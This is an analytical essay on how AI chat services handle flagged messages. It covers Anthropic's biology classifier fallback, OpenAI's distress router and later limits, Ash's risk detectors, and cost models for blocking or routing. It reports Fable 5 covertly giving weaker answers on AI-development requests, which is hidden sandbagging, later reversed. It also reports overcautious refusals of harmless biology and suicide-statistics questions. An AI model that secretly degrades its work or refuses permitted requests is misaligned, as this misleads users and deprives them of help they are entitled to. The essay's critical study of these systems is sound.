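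The biology classifiers, like the cyber ones, check more than the message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists files, search results, connected apps and memory from earlier conversations, so the paper alone can trigger a fallback. Checking files makes sense because Fable can use information in a document as easily as information in a message. But the father can then be flagged for sentences he did not write and may not understand. If he asks Fable to search for similar trials, a page he has never seen could also trigger a fallback.

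If the classifier flags a user's request, the system runs it again on Opus 5, which replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The rest of the conversation stays on Opus 5 unless the user changes the model.

He can select Fable again, but the paper is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message, which won't help much if the trigger is the paper he wants to discuss. If he turns off automatic switching, a flagged message will pause the conversation until he edits it or sends it to a weaker model himself. He can also report the mistake, which may help improve a later version of the classifier but won't get him an answer from Fable that evening.

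He may not lose much, because Opus 5 has narrower biology safeguards and can probably explain the side effects well. A researcher loses more. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. The judges worked for Anthropic and made the comparison before Opus 5 came out, but it is the most direct public measure of what biologists lose when the system sends them to Opus.

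Customers who pay by usage can also lose money. Under the billing rule described in the previous section, they pay for a request that the biology classifier blocks before any output, and the answer from Opus costs extra. Anthropic credits them for part of the cost of rerunning the request, but a laboratory still pays extra when the classifier flags its request by mistake.

When a program sends the request, the switch happens only if the developer has set it up. Otherwise, the user gets no answer. The system returns code 200, which normally means success, along with a reason for stopping. An app that checks only for error codes could easily show the father an empty reply.

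Even a visible switch can be hard to notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log and not in the answer. People testing Fable had to search the logs to find which answers came from Opus.

### The argument from catastrophic misuse

Anthropic defends the classifiers by arguing that one case of misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that people who intend it can look like ordinary scientists. It says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a weapon maker capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Harmless and hostile research also share some methods. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed the blood pressure drug captopril isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment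 that several states probably have biological and chemical weapons programmes.

Even a close look at someone's account may not reveal their intent. Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times story, reports that Anthropic blocked the accounts of several scientists whose work could have helped to make biological weapons, but could not establish whether they had criminal aims. Some of them may have lost access for doing legitimate work. If Anthropic couldn't determine intent for particular accounts, a classifier has little chance of doing so from one request.

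Critics think Anthropic underestimates the harm such caution does. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led the company's effort to build an AI scientist, summed up its policy as "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." He argued, Goldman reports, that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity on balance. Others consider the danger exaggerated and would rather have checks on people who order synthetic genes and other specialised materials, since nobody can make a weapon from text alone.

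The case for caution is strongest in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where a very capable model could add the most. It doesn't apply to questions about how babies are made, and Anthropic never claimed that it did. The company blocked such questions because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months.

That is a reasonable defence of two months of overblocking, especially because people diverted to Opus 4.8 still had the best model generally available before the launch. The defence gets weaker over time for professional biologists, because they are still waiting. Checks on gene orders could make it safer to loosen the classifiers, though they would not replace them.

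### A restriction that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on requests about advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. When Fable detected such a request, it deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page technical document.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the practice "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". By the day after the launch, Anthropic had decided to make the restriction visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The affected requests can now trigger the same kind of visible fallback as biology questions.

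Hiding a restriction does have one advantage. A notice tells attackers that they have reached a boundary, and they can use this to find out where it lies. Anthropic's charge for blocked biology requests is partly an answer to this problem. The company says it charges in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and repeated probing becomes expensive when every attempt costs money. (Honest users pay for their false positives too, but at least they know about them.)

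A hidden restriction makes false positives almost impossible to find, because users can't report what they haven't noticed. Anthropic relies on such reports to learn when its classifiers block harmless requests. If Fable had secretly given poor answers about biology, users would probably have concluded that it was bad at biology. A researcher might also have spent a month following a deliberately weakened answer, when an honest refusal would have let them ask a colleague instead. The disguised refusals that troubled people using chatbots for mental health support create the same problem.

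### Who can get verified

The August update did little for professional biology. Fable still sends most requests about virology, toxicology and drug design to Opus, and Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional research in these areas. The company's solution is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users access to Mythos models with looser biology safeguards but keeps the other safeguards in place.

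The programme started slowly. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers and companies to gain access within weeks. On 27 August, it said it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for access to the newest version.

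Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the programme as one for organisations that do legitimate life sciences research and want to use the models internally. A drug company or a university laboratory fits this description. Anthropic has also mentioned "vetted individuals", but offers no biology equivalent of the Defense tier that independent security researchers can apply for.

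There are sensible reasons to start with organisations. A laboratory has a public record, managers and often biosafety staff, all of which Anthropic can check. Government vetting is also useful against foreign weapons programmes, which could set up a convincing company. But a respectable laboratory may still have members who can't be trusted, and many trustworthy people don't belong to one.

A student may be able to get access through a supervisor with an approved laboratory, but has no obvious way to apply alone. An independent researcher has no laboratory to apply through. The programme does not cover patients or their families, even those who know the literature on one disease better than most doctors.

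Anthropic's other offers to scientists don't solve this. In August it announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for research teams, but the person who registers must lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution, and biologists and chemists on the plan still had to use Opus models. Its grants for rare disease research were more flexible. Anthropic said projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions, so an exemption could depend on the work as well as the institution. Grant applications closed on 2 August.

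Anthropic has extended the same kind of biology filter to Opus 5.5, which falls back to Opus 5 for dual-use requests. Anthropic says it did this because Opus 5.5 is more capable, and the published scores fit that reason. On a protein design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users in September. If Anthropic keeps applying this standard, each stronger model will launch with the filter on. A student writing a thesis on snake venom will keep getting answers from Opus 5, a model released in July, while classmates in other subjects move on to newer ones.

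## ChatGPT's router for sensitive conversations

Anthropic's fallback sends a suspicious question to a weaker model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced nearly the opposite for ChatGPT. When a user seemed to be in acute distress, the system would send the message to a model that OpenAI expected to answer it better. Users would not get an error message, but they still complained.

### The plan and the first tests

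The plan came after OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over long conversations. The acknowledgment followed several cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Classifiers had also let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

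A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a partial remedy. ChatGPT already had a router. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025), it analyses each prompt and picks the model best equipped to process it. The router chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a question before answering. OpenAI now planned to send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

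The tests had begun by 28 September. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". That trigger is much broader than acute distress. It would include a widower describing his wife's last week in hospital, who may be in no danger.

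Turley also said that the router worked one message at a time and that any switch was temporary. A false alarm would therefore have affected a single answer rather than the rest of the conversation, which makes it much less disruptive than it is with Claude Fable 5. The drawback is that the chatbot's manner could change mid-conversation and change back a minute later.

OpenAI might also want such a wide trigger because a false alarm could do little harm. For a fallback, the cut-off for switching was *c*/(*c* + λ), where λ is the weight on a miss and *c* is the harm of a wrong switch relative to a wrong block. If the second model answers every message at least as well as the first, *c* is zero, and the system should switch at the slightest sign of distress. The users who complained thought, in effect, that *c* was much higher than zero.

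### Why people objected when nothing was blocked

Much of the anger concerned GPT-4o, an older model that some users had grown attached to. They had chosen it, often for its warmth, but ChatGPT now used a different model for some of their answers without their agreement. ChatGPT named the active model only if asked, and the next message might go back to GPT-4o, so users had to suspect a switch and ask at the right moment to catch it.

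The trigger seemed to be broad in practice too. The Decoder reported that a user called Lex tested the router and found that it often sent harmless emotional or personal prompts to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness had the same effect. Other users got similar results, and some found an apparent second destination for prompts that might ask for something illegal. These tests were informal, and nobody outside OpenAI could measure what share of harmless messages the router diverted.

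Critics called the system patronising and complained that it failed to separate protections for children from restrictions on everyone. Their complaint is easy to understand in the widower's case. He gets a full answer, perhaps a better one by a clinician's standards, but it comes in an unfamiliar voice just after he has said something painful. People who use chatbots for support said they found it similarly jarring when boilerplate appeared in the middle of a reply.

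OpenAI had a strong reason to override people's choice of model, though. In spring 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Someone whose chatbot agrees with everything is unlikely to choose a stricter one, so an opt-in router would probably have missed many of the people it was meant for.

But that argument doesn't justify keeping quiet about the switch. A small label next to the answer would have left the protection in place, and Anthropic's fallback has one. (A label could do some harm of its own, since a person in distress might read the word "safety" as an accusation.)

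### The October update and the 65–80% drop

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October to better recognise and support people in distress. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* quotes OpenAI as saying that the router would now send sensitive parts of conversations to Instant, to respond quickly as well as helpfully.

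This reversed the September plan. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* explains that OpenAI would now move distressed users who had chosen the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, to Instant, because it had found that Instant did just as well on such messages. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer a hard question, which is a long wait for someone who is panicking.

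The evidence came on 27 October, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The headline figure was a drop of 65–80% in responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI measured the change in three ways:

| Subject of the conversation | Drop in unwanted responses in real traffic | Drop on hard cases, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable responses in automated tests |
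|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The headline comes from the first column, OpenAI's estimate from ordinary use, judged against its own written standards. The column gives no starting rate, so a 65% drop could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

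The first and third columns compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. That makes the clinicians' smaller figures look stranger. In August OpenAI had said that GPT-5 cut poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. If the October update then removed another 65%, the share remaining would be

$$0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.26$$

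or a drop of roughly 74% from GPT-4o. Clinicians who read answers about psychosis, mania and similar problems found 39%. They were judging deliberately difficult conversations, so the two figures can both be right, but theirs is the better guide to the cases where a bad answer matters most.

Even the experts disagreed fairly often, with pairs reaching the same verdict on 71–77% of responses. If they had judged half of all responses acceptable, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between about 0.42 and 0.54. The psychologists who labelled the MindGuard test set had an alpha of 0.57.

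The automated scores need the most caution. A language model graded the answers, and OpenAI says the main measure checks whether the tested model produced anything OpenAI's policies disallow, so an answer that treated ordinary sadness as an emergency might well pass. The choice of test conversations may also have favoured the new model. OpenAI says in its report on the next version, GPT-5.1, that these tests are typically long conversations seeded with bad behaviour from past models. If testers pick conversations because an old model handled them badly, almost any different model will look better on them.

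None of these figures measures the router's effect alone. OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks, and it attributes the self-harm result to "additional safeguards and the improved model". It did not publish the recall or false-positive rate of the system that detected distress.

OpenAI explained why false alarms are unavoidable. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, even a detector that caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would switch the model by mistake more than 20 times for every correct switch.

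### How the router ended for most users

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was removing automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its $5 plan. The release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* mentions only reasoning and presents the change as a way to "maximize choice". The same router had also handled conversations in which users showed distress, so the change removed that safety routing too.

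The rollback had little to do with safety. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, a person familiar with the matter said that slow answers had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. The router had also raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%, and those models are expensive to run. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers at that time.

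OpenAI defended the loss of the safety feature by saying the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. In its published comparison, which The Decoder reproduced, Instant scored about as well as or better than the reasoning models on most tests, including those for mental health and emotional reliance.

The removal probably changed less for distressed free users than it seemed to. Since October the router had been sending messages that showed distress to the Instant model, which most free users were already talking to. It isn't clear whether this was the same model as the "safety" variant that users had identified in September. If the default model is as good as the specialist, the company no longer needs to detect distress to choose a model. Detection errors then can't leave a distressed user with the wrong model or change the chatbot's tone for someone else mid-conversation.

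Users had complained that the router overrode their choice of model by switching individual messages away from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT entirely on 13 February 2026, along with the original GPT-5.

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). In April, OpenAI published an account of ChatGPT's safeguards, which says users in distress should get local crisis resources, encouragement to contact a professional or someone they trust, and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. The account doesn't mention switching them to another model. It is unclear whether paying subscribers still have a safety router.

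### Crises that ChatGPT missed

The October 2025 figures therefore describe a model that ChatGPT no longer uses. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an outside test published in October 2026, provides more recent evidence. The Institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features, rather than a separate model, for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The Institute had tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 in total, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

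ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, it failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. It also fell below the Institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five severe harms the Institute treats as red lines.

Some of those misses may be matters of opinion, since the trainee psychologists in the study by Lyu and colleagues sometimes disagreed about whether a reply needed a crisis resource. The result also seems to conflict with the tests by Nepal and colleagues, in which chatbots nearly always recommended help at first. But their simulated user openly disclosed suicidal thoughts, while the Institute covered several mental health conditions, including disordered eating, so ChatGPT may be missing the less obvious cases.

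The parental alerts did worse. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can receive notifications in certain high-risk situations. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no alert arrived. If the accounts were independent, getting no alerts from 13 of them would make a true alert rate above about 20% unlikely. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the Institute infers that the system depends on accumulated history and not on how serious a message is.

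OpenAI may have partly intended this. It says it notifies parents of possible acute distress only in rare cases, after both its systems and trained reviewers have detected signs of it. Waiting for a pattern reduces false alarms, which can harm a teenager who has confided in a chatbot precisely because home isn't safe. But a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis has no chat history there, and a parent who has linked the accounts may reasonably assume that no alert means their child is all right.

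The age check failed in a similar way. OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as activity times and conversation topics. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them for many days. OpenAI never moved these accounts to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

The Institute takes money from philanthropies and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, although it says it has full editorial independence. It counted missed crises, but a parent or clinician would also want to know how often ChatGPT offers a hotline to a teenager who is sad but not in crisis.

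These misses affect a lot of people even if the conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, so the same rate would mean about 1.5 million people every week.

### Limits that ignore the reason for asking

A router is meant to identify what the user needs, but the limits that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 deliberately apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). The article reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and attackers, even when that detail is available elsewhere online. It won't reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker obtained them, and it will avoid detailed comparisons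 of how much harm different attacks did. People can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, or how to recognise warning signs.

OpenAI expected to begin introducing the limits within weeks. It hasn't said which layer enforces them, so they could come from training, from instructions to the model or from an output filter.

In April OpenAI had said that people might ask neutral questions about violence for "factual, historical, educational, or preventive reasons", and that it aimed to allow those discussions while leaving out operational detail. The October rule no longer allows some of these discussions, and researchers will be the first to notice. A criminologist who wants to know whether a waiting period on gun sales would have stopped past attackers has to ask how they got their guns, and someone studying emergency response needs a timeline of the attack.

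A survivor who hid in a cupboard during a shooting can ask ChatGPT how communities recover, but probably can't ask where the gunman was while she was hiding. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT would help her organize her memories for an inquest, since a careful witness statement partly reconstructs the attack.

The case for ignoring users' stated reasons is that anyone can invent one, as with typed claims of authorisation in cybersecurity. Unlike a newspaper archive, a chatbot can also gather facts that may already be online into one account, compare attackers and keep discussing them for as long as a fixated person wants. It is much less clear that researchers who have verified their identity should face the same limit. OpenAI checks the identities of cybersecurity professionals, but the point-by-point summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)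 includes no equivalent for people who study violence.

Under the written policy, refusing a historian does not count as a false positive, so a system could refuse every historian who asked for a reconstruction and still get a perfect score on a test based on that policy.

Other measures in the announcement do depend on judging the user, including automatically ending chats that seem fixated on violence. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, but OpenAI doesn't define a warning sign and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems even if they show no sign of violent intent. If the age system misclassifies an adult as a teenager, they can confirm their age through an outside company, Persona, but OpenAI has published no figures on how often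 this happens.

OpenAI was under pressure to act. Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police about the alleged attacker (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies the claims. Restricting what everyone can learn about earlier attacks wouldn't fix the failure the lawsuits allege, that the company had noticed a particular person and didn't report them.

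OpenAI now reports more people to law enforcement, or at least discloses how many referrals it makes. It made over 200 between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no count of arrests or charges. One case that OpenAI linked to involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

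OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". It hasn't committed to publishing how many chats it ends, how many accounts it pauses or how often its age predictions are wrong.

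## What a layered system could do with a flagged message

A flag means only that a message may belong to a restricted category, and a system can respond to it in several ways at once. For example, when Slingshot AI's therapy app, Ash, detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, it displays crisis resources, monitors its own replies more closely and continues the conversation.

### Ash's detectors and its chat model

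Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, describe two systems that run side by side. One is the chat model, which Slingshot trained on de-identified psychotherapy data and which should notice risk and offer crisis resources in its own replies. The other is a classifier that checks the user's text without access to the chat model's replies. It works like this:

1. A fast detector picks out any message that might concern suicide or self-harm. Slingshot tuned it for high recall.
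2. A slower language model checks those messages. Slingshot tuned this one for precision.
3. If the second model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and direct ways to reach a person.
4. For up to five more turns, or until the session ends, the system applies extra safety monitoring to the chat model's replies.

The system can tolerate many false alarms from the fast first detector because the slower second model removes most of them. Suppose 50 of 10,000 messages express real risk. The fast detector catches 49 of them and wrongly flags 995 other messages. The slow model then keeps 95% of the correct flags and discards 95% of the wrong ones, which leaves about 47 correct banners and 50 wrong ones. The slow model reads only about a tenth of the messages. But each stage misses some real cases, so together they catch 93% of them, fewer than either would alone.

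The banner and the reply come from different systems, so someone who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may see the banner while Ash continues discussing the subject they raised. A false alarm therefore disrupts the conversation much less than a block would.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations

Slingshot tested this arrangement on 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model reviewed each conversation four times and marked possible signs of risk. Two clinical psychologists then read the conversations that this model had marked but Ash's classifier had not flagged, and a third settled their disagreements.

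| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a mark | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge marked | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Not flagged, so sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists found real risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Real risk and no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

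The study's end-to-end miss rate was 0.38%, or three failures among 800 marked conversations. All three involved self-harm with no sign of suicidal intent, and none was flagrant. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. In another, the user later left a comment thanking Ash because the urge had passed.

Among the marked conversations, the classifier missed 80 with real risk and correctly caught at most 456, so its recall was at most 85%. An app that relied on the classifier alone would have missed those 80, but the chat model offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. The classifier didn't flag messages that contained only the code, but the chat model recognised it and offered help.

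The 0.38% is hard to interpret because its denominator, all 800 conversations, includes 264 in which the psychologists found no risk, so there was nothing to miss. The psychologists did not check the 456 that the classifier had flagged. If all 456 involved real risk, the miss rate was 3 in 536, or 0.56%, and if half did, it was about 1%.

The denominator also leaves out 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't mark, or in December marked only once or twice. If one in a thousand of those contained a risk that Ash failed to address, Ash had about 19 more misses, roughly six times as many as the audit found. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their rate is a lower bound.

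A conversation counts as a success in this audit if crisis resources appeared, whether or not they helped the person. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) argues that the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse, and the audit wasn't designed to answer it.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot. The study also covers only misses, which its authors consider the greater clinical concern. They regard false alarms as less harmful in an app than in a clinic, where a false alarm can put someone in hospital needlessly. Yet their instructions to the judge model include the line "False positives are deeply harmful" and describe a wrong flag as jarring and damaging to trust. Counting false alarms too would have helped to settle the question.

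Ash's chat model seems too cautious. Stamatis and colleagues asked it 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, with the classifier switched off. Clinicians in an earlier study had rated four of the questions very low risk, including which American state has the highest suicide rate. One of the questions' creators explained in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) that nobody can use the answer to hurt themselves. Three versions of GPT-5 always answered these four questions directly, but Ash did so only 5% of the time. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly in only 25 of 100 runs.

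Ash did much better when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. It gave 93 direct answers out of 100, compared with 80 for each GPT model. It seems to treat almost anyone who raises the subject as a possible patient. That's defensible for a therapy app, but it would make a general chatbot useless to a student or a journalist.

### Anthropic's help banner

Anthropic has a simpler arrangement on Claude.ai, where a small classifier scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. If it finds either, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or other local services. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries.

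Because the classifier is designed to flag fiction, a novelist writing about a character's suicide will sometimes see helpline numbers. This is a minor interruption for the novelist, who can keep writing. The numbers may also reach a few people who are really writing about themselves.

Anthropic doesn't give the classifier's recall or false-positive rate. Its published figures are for the main models, which are now several versions old. In tests with single, artificial messages, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, and responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly dangerous ones. In longer conversations, only 86% of its behaviour met Anthropic's standard. That score counts both refusing too much and sharing too much as failures, so it doesn't show which was more common.

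### When to answer, block or route

The cut-off used earlier for Anthropic's biology classifiers also works with separate costs in place of λ. Let *p* be the chance that an ordinary answer to a message leads to harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate user. Answering has an expected cost of *pH* and blocking one of (1 − *p*)*B*, so blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

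With invented costs of *H* = 100 and *B* = 20, the system should block when *p* is above 20/120, or about 0.17.

Routing adds a third choice. Suppose it costs 0.5 for every message, in computing and delay, and leaves a tenth of the harm that answering would do and a tenth of the harm that blocking would do. Its expected cost is then

$$\text{route} = 0.5 + 0.1\,[\,pH + (1-p)B\,] = 2.5 + 8p$$

| Chance of harm, *p* | Answer | Block | Route |
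|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.40 | 40.0 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.90 | 90.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |

Routing is the best option for messages with a risk between about 0.03 and 0.63. The system should answer messages below that range and block those above it. A system that can only answer or block has to answer a message at 0.16 and block one at 0.18, although they are almost equally risky.

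Flagged messages from real filters can easily fall in the routing range. If 1% of traffic is harmful, about 3% of Gemma-2-9B's flags are correct, by the earlier estimate. At *p* = 0.03, blocking every flagged message would have about six times the expected loss of answering them all, and routing would have slightly less than answering. At the same base rate, about 23% of the larger MindGuard's flags would be correct. Blocking would then have a lower expected loss than answering (15.5 against 23), but routing would have the lowest, at 4.3.

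These calculations depend on knowing *p*, and a classifier's score is a poor substitute. Azure's scores, for example, measure severity. A survivor's police statement almost certainly belongs to the category of sexual violence, even though helping her write it is very unlikely to harm anyone. An operator has to estimate *p* separately for each kind of message by checking what happened with messages at each score.

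The harms vary too. Farinhas and colleagues warn that treating all distress as unsafe can make people less willing to disclose, so a single block may also prevent conversations the user would have had later. If *B* is 100 for someone disclosing abuse, blocking is better than answering only when *p* exceeds 0.5.

### An answer limited by content

OpenAI's "safe completions" are a way to reduce harm without refusing a whole subject. Older models learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's o3 received two questions that asked for the same technical information about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

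Safe completion instead judges what the answer contains. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples of three responses: a full answer to a harmless question, a general answer without operational detail when the content is restricted, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative when even part of the request would be unsafe. In the second stage, one grading model scores each answer's safety *s* and another scores its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

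$$r = h \times s$$

A dangerous answer with a safety score (*s*) of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is completely safe, but if its helpfulness is 0.1, its reward is only 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview. A refusal can also score well if it gives a reason and offers something useful.

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves work, for instance, can get a broad summary of common methods.

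OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated the safe-completion version's answers safe 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They also found it more helpful in 53% of pairs of answers and less helpful in 30%. In a separate test on 620 prompts about biological risks, the safe-completion version was as safe as the other and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

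OpenAI's own staff produced these results, using prompts about wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and private information. The reported categories didn't include suicide or abuse disclosures, so the study can't show whether survivors get better answers. The new version was slightly less safe in one category, openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, although its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

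A test in Slingshot's paper was less favorable to GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way. The test used 30 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drug use from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. A judge model rated 20% of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 6% of Ash's. Slingshot competes with ChatGPT for people seeking support, and it tested the models without ChatGPT's other safeguards. But if a model misjudges which details are dangerous, judging the answer's content will fail just as judging the subject did.

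### Four flagged messages

A good handler depends on what the person needs as well as on the risk.

| Message | Handler | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| A survivor asks for help with a police statement about a rape | The main model, with instructions for personal accounts of abuse | Help with the statement, no notice about the flag, and one brief offer of support services |
| A man writes that he wants to die | The main model with crisis instructions, a banner, and trained staff if the service has any | A direct question about his safety, a choice of ways to reach a person, and whether anyone else may read the chat |
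| A researcher asks about altering a virus for gene therapy | A model that limits its answer by content, or a weaker model | The general answer, a note on what it omits and which model wrote it, and how to apply for verified access |
| Someone asks how to poison a named colleague | A refusal, followed by human review if the threat seems credible | A plain refusal and a way to report a mistake |

For the survivor, *p* might be 0.001. The expected loss would then be 0.1 for answering, 2.5 for routing and 20 for blocking, so the system should answer as soon as it has worked out what the message is. This requires a second check of the whole conversation. The system should also pass the result of that check to the output filter, which may otherwise block the finished statement. The instructions should require the model to keep her own words, since a polished rewrite could understate what happened.

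The rule needs a correction for the man who wants to die, because it assumes that blocking a truly dangerous message prevents the harm. Here the person in danger is the one who gets blocked. If being cut off does him harm *K*, blocking costs (1 − *p*)*B* + *pK*, and it beats answering only when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H-K}$$

With *K* at 50, the cut-off rises from 0.17 to 0.29. With *K* at 100, which equals the harm the filter was meant to prevent, blocking is never better than answering. The main model can ask him what he meant and what stops him from calling someone, which is close to what users and clinicians wanted from a refusal. ChatGPT's router, which could send distressed users to a different model, was another attempt at this.

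The researcher's question is harder because *H* could be enormous. If *H* is 100,000 and everything else stays the same, blocking beats answering whenever *p* is above 0.02%. Routing that leaves a tenth of the harm is the best option only when *p* is between about 0.003% and 0.17%, because the remaining harm is still very large. For riskier questions, routing is worthwhile only if the handler removes nearly all the dangerous content and still gives a useful answer. Verified access can help by giving the company a better estimate of *p* before the question arrives.

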